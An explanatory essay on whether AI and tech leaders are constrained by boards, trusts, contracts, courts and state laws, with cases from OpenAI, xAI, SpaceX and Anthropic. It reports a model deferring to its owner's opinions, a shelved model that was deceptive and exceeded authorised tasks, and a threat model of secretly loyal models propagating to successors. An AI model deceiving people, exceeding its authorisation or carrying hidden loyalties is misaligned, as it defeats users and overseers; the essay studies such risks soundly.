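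OpenAI's founders worried about one person controlling advanced AI long before they had built any. They set up the organisation as a nonprofit in 2015. By 2017 they needed more money and were discussing a for-profit company, which Musk wanted to control, at least at first. That September Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, another founder, in an email that later became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

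Sutskever wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at almost any mental work. He acknowledged that Musk had said he did not want to control the finished technology, but he thought it was a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to. He also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

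Sutskever objected to the structure, since "if you chose to" leaves Musk's intentions open. But he also doubted those intentions, because he thought the negotiations had shown how much absolute control mattered to Musk. The talks broke down, and Musk left the board in 2018.

According to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), OpenAI's remaining founders moved its business into a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion. The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the subsidiary and chose their own successors. They capped investors' profits and told investors it would be wise to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

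Under this arrangement, no founder could outvote the board. Altman publicly welcomed this in June 2023, saying that nobody should trust any one person with this technology and that it was important for the board to be able to fire him.

### Five days in November 2023

The board had six members, including Altman and Brockman. At noon on 17 November the other four told Altman by video call that they were dismissing him. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Microsoft, which then owned 49 per cent of the subsidiary, learned of the dismissal only moments before the public statement.

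The directors had the legal power to do this. When Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told them that it could not be their duty to let the company die, one replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". This was a defensible reading of the nonprofit's purpose, but it was unlikely to win over anyone who worked there.

Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees then signed a letter saying they would join them there unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Sutskever, who had helped to dismiss Altman, also signed. On 22 November the board gave in. Only one of the four directors who had removed Altman kept his seat, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

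The directors could dismiss Altman, but they could not make engineers work for his replacement. Many employees also held shares that might have become worthless if the company collapsed. The board therefore had the authority to check Altman but not the ability, and his popularity with staff and investors protected him better than any extra votes could have.

Fried and Reiter think the directors made things worse by the directors' own standards. In their account, the directors acted at least partly out of concern for safety, yet Altman stayed while several of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start rival companies. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors answerable to investors would have caused such a crisis. They are probably right, but such directors might never have dismissed a successful chief executive over safety, so avoiding a crisis would not have protected the public.

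It is also unclear how much the dispute was about safety. In March 2024, OpenAI's new board published a summary of an outside law firm's review. According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, not from concerns about product safety. However, the new board had reason to want the matter closed. The episode is good evidence that a right to dismiss a leader may not be enough, but weaker evidence that a commercially minded leader defeated a board devoted to safety.

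### What the attorneys general preserved

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the nonprofit would own a large stake in the business but no longer control it. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* objected, asking why safeguards that Altman had described to Congress as important in 2023 had become obstacles to the company's mission in 2024.

Some of the pressure on OpenAI's limits came from investors. According to Fried and Reiter, the Japanese investment group SoftBank had made new funding conditional on OpenAI removing its cap on profits. A chief executive with different values might still have needed the money.

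OpenAI could not make the change alone. Because it had started as a charity, the attorneys general of California and Delaware had authority over it, and after talks with them it agreed in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control. They approved a revised plan that October. The profit cap went, but they insisted on several conditions:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company, although it owns only 26 per cent of it.
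- On matters of safety and security, the directors must consider only the company's mission and ignore shareholders' returns.
- A committee of the Foundation can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own limits on risk.

The attorneys general succeeded where the board had failed in 2023, partly because the company's legal obligations would have remained even if its employees had left for Microsoft. Their success also depended on chance, since the company would not have needed their approval if it had never been a charity.

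Under the new arrangement, all but one of the Foundation's eight directors also sit on the company's board. They include Altman, who therefore has a say in choosing the people who could dismiss him. This is much less separation than Madison wanted. The safety committee is a partial exception, because its chair must not sit on the company's board.

The conditions may not last either. Fried told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the conditions before it sells shares to the public. He added that Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants".

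### What Musk's lawsuit decided

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million when it was a nonprofit. In 2024 he sued, claiming its leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose and enriched themselves. A trial could have shown whether a founder's promise to run a charity binds him after the charity becomes valuable.

The court never reached that question. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-member advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding (Michigan Public, 2026). Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) explains that the jury thought he had known of the restructuring plans by 2021, which put his suit outside the three-year limit. The jurors did not rule on the merits of his complaint (Fortune, 2026).

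Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though the judge suggested that this would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact. According to DW, Musk said the judge had handed out a "free license to loot charities", but a donor who sued in time could still bring the same claim. Still, the case shows how weak a lawsuit can be as a check on a technology leader. One of the richest people in the world took two years to get a verdict, and it left the central accusation undecided.

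### Starlink in Ukraine

Musk himself was the leader nobody could overrule when his satellites became part of a war. SpaceX runs Starlink, a satellite internet service, and sent terminals to Ukraine within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022. Ukrainian troops soon depended on Starlink to communicate and fly drones. Musk said he wanted to keep Ukraine connected without helping to start a wider war.

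Musk then refused a request from Ukrainian officials to extend Starlink coverage near Crimea for a sea drone attack on the Russian fleet. He said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk wrongly said that he had secretly ordered engineers to switch off coverage there as the drones approached, and this version has been widely repeated. Isaacson corrected it within days of the first extracts appearing, saying that there had been no coverage to switch off, and Musk gave the same account.

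Reuters published a more serious allegation in July 2025. People familiar with the order told Reuters that in late September 2022 Musk had told SpaceX to cut existing coverage in areas including part of the Kherson region, where Ukraine was trying to retake territory. At least a hundred terminals went offline, and Ukrainian soldiers lost contact with their drones while trying to surround Russian troops. SpaceX suggested that the report was inaccurate.

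If Reuters is right, Musk interfered directly with soldiers who had come to rely on him. If only Isaacson's corrected version is right, he declined to offer a new service, which any company may normally do. In both accounts, the outcome of a military operation depended on one businessman's estimate of the risk of nuclear war. He may have estimated it well, but the Ukrainians could not appeal his decision and had no comparable network to turn to.

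In June 2023 the US Defense Department confirmed that it was buying Starlink services for Ukraine. A contract can specify in advance where coverage must be available, which replaces some of the owner's discretion with an obligation. This one gave the US, Ukraine's main supporter, a way to hold Musk to agreed terms, whatever he thought about the war.

### A chatbot that looked up its owner's opinions

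Musk's influence over Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, is harder to trace than an order to an engineer. He has said he wants Grok to seek the truth as far as possible. The formal check on this aim was xAI's own review of changes to the instructions Grok receives before each conversation.

That review failed at least twice in early 2025. In February, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A senior xAI engineer said an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. In May, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa to users who had asked about baseball or software. Musk has often promoted similar claims about South Africa. The company said the cause was an unauthorised change but did not name the person who made it.

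Nobody has shown that Musk ordered either change, and an employee trying to please him could have made both. If so, good intentions at the top would not have prevented them, but a review that no single employee could bypass might have. After the second incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions and have staff monitor its answers around the clock. Publishing the instructions lets outsiders see some changes, but not how the company trains the model.

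In July 2025 users noticed that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on disputed subjects such as the war in Gaza. xAI explained that the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own but was made by xAI, so it looked for what the company or Musk might think. On this account, Grok's training led it to defer to its owner without anyone telling it to, which means that a leader's views can spread through a model even when he doesn't try to spread them.

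Musk has also intervened openly. The New York Times reported in September 2025 that when Grok's answer to a question about the biggest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation, Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day the answer was low birth rates, one of his favourite concerns. The newspaper tested successive versions of Grok on a set of political questions and found that the company's changes had moved more than half of the answers to the right.

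Other companies also choose their models' instructions, and their staff have political views. This case stands out because Musk's displeasure so quickly changed the answer for everybody who asked. A person with different politics could have done the same, so replacing Musk with someone more agreeable would change the answers without giving users any more say over them.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders, who had worked at OpenAI, tried a different way of binding themselves. Their Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share that lets it elect directors. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the trust would at first choose one of five directors, and later three, as time passed or the company reached certain milestones. This gradual phasing-in let the company raise money while the trust was still weak. Anthropic's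 *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the arrangements insulate trustees from any financial interest in the company, so that they can weigh the public's interests against those of shareholders.

Four trustees were in place and one seat was empty when the company filed to go public. Lichtenberg lists them as Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and physicist Christopher Stubbs. Zinner reports that they serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

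The trust's right to elect most of the board survived the November 2026 listing and has no expiry date. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the trust can generally also remove the directors it elects. But Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. If the trustees thought Amodei was doing something dangerous, they could not order him to stop. They would have to persuade their four directors to act, or find new directors who would.

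Critics have long doubted whether the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized the company for not publishing the trust's details, and said that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish it. Before the listing, a large enough majority of shareholders could dismiss the trustees, a power Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch".

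Fried and Reiter approve of the switch because they fear that guardians who answer to nobody will do too much. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed that independent directors, who chose their own successors, would protect the company's social mission. In 2021 the directors decided not to renew the licence of its Israeli distributor. Unilever's shares lost billions of dollars during the dispute that followed. In 2022 Unilever let the distributor sell the ice cream permanently, so the directors had brought about the opposite of what they wanted.

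Fried and Reiter know of only three companies with guardians of this kind, and Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. The directors at Ben & Jerry's lost because Unilever could work around them, which could equally be a reason to give guardians more power instead of creating a way to end it.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the October filing shows that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. At OpenAI in 2023, a popular leader and his staff defeated the board without any formal right to do so. If Mowshowitz is correct, Anthropic's founders and employees would have that right. He expects the founders to largely run the company while enough of them remain, and the trust to take over when they leave. The trust may therefore restrain the founders' successors more than the founders themselves.

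The trust has so far avoided the kind of crisis that OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's went through. The lack of a crisis could mean that the trustees agree with the founders or that they feel unable to oppose them.

### The dispute with the Defense Department

Anthropic's sharpest conflict has been with the US government. In July 2025 the company won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human involved. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

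Amodei refused, arguing in a statement that February that mass surveillance at home was incompatible with democratic values and that current AI was too unreliable to control weapons by itself. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, then sanctioned Anthropic under two supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Such laws exist mainly to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of government systems. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. On 27 August a federal court ruled that the department's designation of the company was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

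No rule required Amodei to refuse the department's terms, and he risked far more than one contract by doing so. The case gives some support to the view that a leader's intentions matter most, since a chief executive who cared only about revenue would probably have accepted.

Officials objected that a private company should not decide how an elected government defends the country. They said the department already had to obey the law, and that Congress and the courts, unlike Amodei, had the authority to say what the law should be. This objection is serious even if Amodei's judgement is good. Anyone uneasy about Musk deciding where Ukrainian drones could fly has reason to be uneasy about another executive deciding which military uses of AI are acceptable.

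The objection is stronger the more the government needs the company, because a supplier has no power over a customer that can easily buy elsewhere. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, Altman announced an agreement between OpenAI and the department, which he said contained similar limits on surveillance and the use of force. The department therefore had another supplier, and Amodei's refusal did not amount to a veto. If Anthropic's models had been far ahead of everyone else's, refusing to supply them would have come close to making defence policy.

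Officials were also free to look for another supplier without punishing Anthropic. The department went beyond defending its right to make military decisions when it used the supply-chain laws to try to punish the company for disagreeing. Anthropic needed a court to protect it, much as the translator would need one to protect her from the owner of her network.

The dispute left whoever runs each company to decide whether to allow these uses. A later chief executive could drop both of Anthropic's limits to win back the business. Congress could pass a law banning or allowing these uses, so that the decision no longer depended on an executive's conscience.

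### A shelved model and a moral promise

In one example of restraint, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported on 28 September 2026. Saachi Jain, who leads the company's safety work, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive than it should have been and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

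OpenAI gave up a release during a close race, which is some evidence that its leaders care about more than speed. But a company that sells AI agents to businesses also has commercial reasons to hold back one that deceives people and exceeds its instructions. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Outsiders cannot tell whether managers would have made the same choice if the Foundation's safety committee had lacked the power to make it for them.

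The next day Trump and the companies' leaders signed their "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Its formal name is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The signatories included Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, and Brockman, who signed for OpenAI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

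Each company agreed to hire an independent auditor to assess its internal controls and to set up a board committee to consider the results. Trump told reporters that the leaders "understand that they have to self-police" and suggested that about ten people might oversee the whole enterprise. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms of the commitment as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." No public body can punish a company for breaking the commitment.

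Trump also called the commitment "almost like a constitution", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. But it has nothing like the rival branches of Madison's constitution, since an auditor's findings go to the company's own board. An honest auditor might still embarrass a company if the findings became public, and the text leaves room for later laws. Until such laws pass, the commitment adds little to what a conscientious leader would do anyway, and it gives nobody a way to stop a leader who isn't conscientious.

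### Comparing the cases

The table gives a judgement on each case. Some judgements are more certain than others, because nobody can rerun events with a different person in charge.

| Case | With a different leader | With a stronger check |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's dismissal | A less popular chief executive would probably have stayed dismissed | A board with support among staff or investors might have prevailed |
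| OpenAI's restructuring | Another leader would have faced similar pressure to raise money | The attorneys general did preserve the nonprofit's control |
| Starlink | Another owner might have agreed to Ukraine's request | A contract could have settled coverage in advance |
| Grok | The answers would have leaned differently | An independent review might have blocked unauthorised changes |
| Anthropic and the Defense Department | Many executives would have accepted the terms | A law could have banned or permitted the disputed uses |
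| GPT-6.1 Astra | A more reckless leader might have released it | A binding standard could have required the delay |

A different leader could have changed the result in most of these cases, as we would expect if character matters more when checks are weak. The restructuring is the main exception. The need for money would have pushed almost anyone towards it, and outside officials limited how far it went.

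We can't tell from these cases how often technology leaders abuse their power. The cases are famous because something dramatic happened. A leader who quietly accepted a board's advice would not have made the news, and neither would one whose wrongdoing was never discovered. Three of the episodes involve Musk, so they are partly evidence about one unusual man. Many of the details come from people with a stake in the story, including the parties to lawsuits and companies explaining their own mistakes.

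Amodei's refusal, OpenAI's delay and Musk's decision not to extend coverage to Crimea were all acts of restraint that no rule required, and each may have prevented harm. They show that intentions can protect people when nothing else does. But whether we call such a decision principled or arrogant tends to depend on whether we agree with it. Some people who admire Amodei for refusing the Defense Department condemn Musk for refusing Ukraine, though both were private executives deciding what an army could do with their products. The better reason for treating the two differently is that the department could turn to another supplier and the Ukrainians could not.

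The people who overruled a leader or a government usually did not depend on the losing side for their jobs. Altman had not appointed the attorneys general, and Hegseth could not dismiss the judge who ruled against his department. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, so they may be independent enough to overrule the company's leaders. We will know more when the trustees disagree with the founders and their staff.

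## Is it better to choose good leaders or to constrain all of them?

Anthropic's trustees can influence the company by electing directors they trust or by removing directors who let them down. In *Federalist 57*, Madison wrote that a constitution should both find rulers with wisdom and virtue and then take "the most effectual precautions for keeping them virtuous". The lecture slides *Influence over Elected Officials* (2019) use this passage to introduce the purpose of elections.

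Political scientists use "selection" to mean choosing better people and "sanction" to mean rewarding or punishing whoever holds the post. People who see the danger in leaders' intentions tend to rely on selection, while those who see it in the structure of power want sanctions that would work on anyone.

### Who answers to whom?

In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, Fearon (2012) calls one person accountable to another if there is an understanding that she should act on the other's behalf and the other can reward or punish her. One of his examples is a chief executive and her board. At Meta this accountability is very weak, because Zuckerberg casts most of the votes that elect the board. The users of a social network are in an even weaker position, because nobody has agreed that its chief executive should act for them.

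Keeping the best available leader can conflict with punishing misconduct. Suppose a café owner learns that his manager has been giving her friends the best shifts. He wants to dismiss her as a warning to future managers, but the only other applicant can't do basic arithmetic, so he keeps her. If she knew about the other applicant all along, the threat of dismissal never restrained her. A board that thinks its founder is irreplaceable has the same problem, which gets worse the more gifted the founder is.

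### A bad leader who waits

A leader who fears dismissal may behave well only while the fear lasts. In *Principled Agents?*, Besley asks what would make politicians act in the public interest rather than their own. Economists often study this question with a model that has two terms of office, and an invented example shows how it works.

Suppose a chief executive can serve two terms. The pay and standing of the post are worth 2 to him each term, and he gains another 3 in any term in which he abuses his power. The board can dismiss him after his first term, but he leaves after the second whatever he does.

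A good leader behaves well in both terms. A bad one can behave well in the first term and abuse his power in the second, which gives him 2 + 5 = 7. If he abuses his power from the start, he gets 5 in the first term and another 5 in the second if the board hasn't caught him. When the board has a 50 per cent chance of catching him, this is worth 7.5 on average, so he starts at once. When the chance is 80 per cent, it is worth only 6, so he waits until the second term. The two options are worth the same to him when the chance is 60 per cent.

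| What the bad leader faces | First term | Second term |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can remove him | Abuses his power | Abuses his power |
| 50 per cent chance of dismissal for abuse | Abuses his power | Abuses his power if he is still there |
| 80 per cent chance of dismissal for abuse | Behaves | Abuses his power |
| The same, and a court can punish abuse in either term | Behaves | Behaves |

In the last row, the court has an 80 per cent chance of discovering abuse and imposes a penalty of 4. His expected penalty for abuse is therefore 3.2, slightly more than he gains from it.

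The first row applies to a founder with a majority of the votes. If he is bad, he gets 10 by abusing his power in both terms and loses 3 for each term he behaves. Courts, customers and staff may still restrain him, but his board adds no further restraint.

Research on Brazilian mayors suggests that this happens outside models too. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011), Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan used federal audits of towns chosen by lottery and found that mayors who could stand for re-election misappropriated 27 per cent less money than those barred by a term limit.

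An effective board also learns less about its leader. If abuse carries an 80 per cent chance of dismissal, bad leaders behave like good ones in the first term and begin the second with a clean record. This is especially dangerous if their power has grown by then. Suppose abuse does damage of 1 in the first term and 10 in the second. Every bad leader then waits and does damage of 10. If the board caught only half of them, bad leaders would start in the first term, and the average damage would be about 6, ignoring the small chance that a replacement is bad too. Nobody would deliberately run a careless board, so the remedy is to keep some sanction in force until the end of the second term.

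Making the job more attractive could also help, because a leader would then have more to lose. Besley's *Paying Politicians* examines this idea using data on American governors. In the invented example, if the value of the post rose from 2 to 6, the chance of dismissal needed to make a bad leader wait would fall from 60 to about 33 per cent. But a rise in pay would mean little to a billionaire, and a more valuable post wouldn't help if the board couldn't remove him.

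Acharya, Lipnowski and Ramos model politicians' whole careers and find that voters do best by giving more job security to those who have performed well. As a result, politicians tend to work less hard the longer they stay in office. That may be acceptable as a way to reward a hard-working mayor, but it seems unwise with the head of a frontier AI company, whose power may be growing every year while scrutiny declines.

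### What founder control can protect

Leaders who can lose their jobs may try too hard to please whoever can dismiss them. Maskin and Tirole show in *The Politician and the Judge* that elections let the public screen and discipline officials but can also lead officials to pander to public opinion and neglect minorities. This is one reason for giving some decisions to judges whom voters can't remove. Similarly, a chief executive who fears impatient investors might release a model before her engineers have finished testing it.

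Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani make the best-known case for founder control in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016). They argue that a founder may see value in a plan that she can't prove to anyone else. Suppose a café manager wants to close for two months to rebuild the kitchen. The owner can't tell whether she is far-sighted or mistaken, and they may disagree even though both are honest. If he can overrule her, he may block the plan before it has a chance to work. In a company, outside investors share in the profits if the founder is right, so they may let her keep control.

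This argument helps explain why sensible people buy shares with few votes. They can read the terms and pay less if they dislike them. But people affected by the company's products haven't agreed to any terms, and a founder's vision may be worth a lot to investors partly because the harm it does falls on other people. Founder control protects the public only if the founder wants it to, for instance when she uses her votes to delay a dangerous product.

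The evidence on how investors fare is also mixed. Technology companies with unequal voting shares have done well in the years after listing, though some research finds that the advantage fades. *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie, 2009) found that when the gap between insiders' voting power and their stock ownership was wider, chief executives received higher pay and made acquisitions that were worse for shareholders. This is what we would expect if some of them used their control for their own benefit.

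Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel (2017), in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, propose a compromise in which the founder's extra votes expire after a fixed period, such as ten years, unless the other shareholders vote to extend them. They warn of cases like Sumner Redstone, who still controlled the media companies Viacom and CBS in his nineties, while people argued in court about his mental capacity. An expiry date gives a founder time to prove she was right, and makes it possible to remove her before her career ends. This seems reasonable for a software company, but ten years may be too long for one whose technology could change the balance of power in two or three.

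### Can rules make decent people worse?

The economist Bruno Frey argues in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997) that planning for knaves, as Hume advised, can produce more of them. Many people behave well because they think it is right, he says, and laws that treat them as cheats weaken this motive. Part of his evidence is that tax evasion was lower in Swiss cantons where citizens voted directly on more decisions. Those cantons may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that trust made people honest.

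Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported a more direct test in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). They followed ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. When parents collected their children late, a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3, for parents who were more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents at those centres rose and settled at about twice its earlier level, while lateness at the other four hardly changed. After the six centres dropped the fine in week 17, parents there went on arriving late.

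Parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine made lateness seem like a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that parents hadn't known what would happen if they were often late, and learned from the fine that it would cost them only $3.

Both explanations are reasons to avoid small fines for rich companies, because a chief executive who would have been ashamed to break a safety promise might start to treat the fine as an expense. They are a much weaker reason to avoid dismissal, because a leader who has lost his post can't pay to keep abusing it.

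The experiment is also weak evidence about how powerful people respond to oversight in general. The centres introduced a fine where there had been none, and nobody inspected the parents or overruled them. Frey himself thinks the effect depends on how people understand a rule, since they resent one that seems designed to control them but may accept one that seems to recognise their good conduct. So a rule for every frontier AI company would probably harm a conscientious leader's motives less than one that singled her out.

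### Vetting, pledges and donations

If the danger lies in intentions, the natural safeguard is to examine leaders before they take power. In Britain, regulators must approve a bank's chief executive as "fit and proper", and they can later withdraw that approval. But the technology leaders with the most secure control are mostly founders, whom nobody vetted for the power they now have. A similar test for AI companies would be most useful when a founder hands over to someone else.

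Leaders can also make promises about their money. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. In 2015 Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, pledged to give away 99 per cent of their Facebook shares during their lives.

Someone who will give away most of a fortune has less reason to cut corners to enlarge it. If the bad leader in the two-term example wanted only money and gave away 80 per cent of his gains from abuse, he would keep 0.6 instead of 3. But he might want power more than money, or believe that only he can be trusted with power, and giving money away removes neither motive. Zuckerberg still controls Meta more than a decade after making his pledge.

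We also learn most from vetting and pledges about people who take them seriously. A careful founder may sign a pledge that restricts her more than any law would, but a cynical founder can sign the same pledge and ignore it. Pledges are more useful when someone else can enforce them, for example when a founder irrevocably transfers shares to an independent body.

### Can a model refuse its own developer?

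Safeguards that address the structure of power have to work no matter who is in charge. One of the newest is training AI systems to refuse monstrous orders, as human staff might have done.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. It says Claude must never help a person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy, and should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately even if Anthropic asks. To judge whether power is legitimate, the constitution tells Claude to consider whether people gained it by a fair process, whether courts, elections or the press can hold them to account, and whether they act openly.

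This could be a strong safeguard, because every copy of Claude should refuse in the same way, and no outsider has to discover the plan first. But under the constitution, Claude should not resist retraining by Anthropic, for the good reason that a model with mistaken values should not be able to protect them. A leader who controlled the training could therefore remove the instruction to refuse. The constitution also applies only to Anthropic's main, generally available models, and the company says it trains some specialised models that don't fully fit it.

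Forethought warns that a chief executive could tell an AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and that those models could then build the same loyalty into their successors. AI systems need to be made to refuse such orders before they do most of the training, while human engineers can still notice if someone removes that safeguard.

Forethought therefore recommends that AI companies set rules against misuse, enforce them by technical means and have auditors look for secret loyalties. A published instruction shows the public what a company intends its model to refuse. But it constrains the leader only if someone he can't dismiss can test whether the models the company uses internally still refuse the same requests.

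### What do the new state laws require?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). New York followed with the RAISE Act. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two. The three laws' main duties fall on companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10^26 computing operations.

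| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties a year later |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

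Many of these laws' requirements are about disclosure. A company has to publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and a report when it releases a new frontier model. Users and journalists can read these documents, but reading them doesn't prevent a company from acting.

In California, companies send a state emergency office summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. CalMatters notes that these summaries and incident reports are exempt from public-records law. Officials may therefore learn about a danger that the public can't see, which is useful if they have the power and the will to act on it.

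The laws contain a few real checks. Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own published framework faces a civil penalty, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but the company writes the framework and can change it if it publishes the new version with its reasons. SB 53 also bars companies from silencing employees whose work involves assessing or managing serious safety risks, if they reasonably believe that the company is endangering the public or breaking the law (ZwillGen sets out the conditions). An engineer on another team who discovered a hidden loyalty might not be protected. Large companies must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns.

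Illinois goes furthest by requiring an independent audit every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from disclosure to verification, because outsiders will no longer have to rely only on documents the company wrote. But the company hires the auditor, who checks whether it has met its obligations, not whether its plans are wise. California's SB 53 doesn't require audits. An earlier draft would have required them from 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

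The penalties look small relative to the size of the companies. A company with annual revenue of $500 million would lose 0.6 per cent of it to a $3 million penalty. Anthropic raised about 27,000 times that penalty when it listed on the stock market. If leaders care only about money, such penalties may work like the fines in Haifa. The penalties may still deter a leader who fears the publicity, and a company could face several at once. In Illinois only the attorney general can impose them, because the law gives private citizens no right to sue, according to the software distributor Carahsoft.

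A more basic limit is that the laws define danger narrowly. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The legislators were thinking of weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control. A leader who trained a chatbot to favour politicians friendly to him might injure nobody and destroy no property, so he could comply with all of these duties while abusing his power.

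None of the three laws lets an official block a model's release or remove a company's chief executive. The early California proposals were tougher, and Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* reports that they included a "kill switch" for some AI systems. The laws that passed make certain kinds of wrongdoing easier to discover and increase the penalties for lying about them, but they leave the decisions with the leaders.

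### What could an outside reviewer see?

Anthropic has already let outsiders examine its work without a law requiring it. The best test so far involves METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to employees'. It said evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

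METR's access has grown quickly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's internal risk report. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (AI pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review, but did neither.

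METR had much more access for its next study, which looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing, staffing and unreleased models' test scores. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models for the work. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that the company could turn down individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

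METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The public can't check most of the reasoning because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR controlled its own conclusions and could reveal that redactions had occurred, but Anthropic decided what to redact. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

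A year earlier, METR had judged Anthropic's redactions to a different report "justified on balance" (METR, 2025). This time it recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, according to Brinsa, and said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

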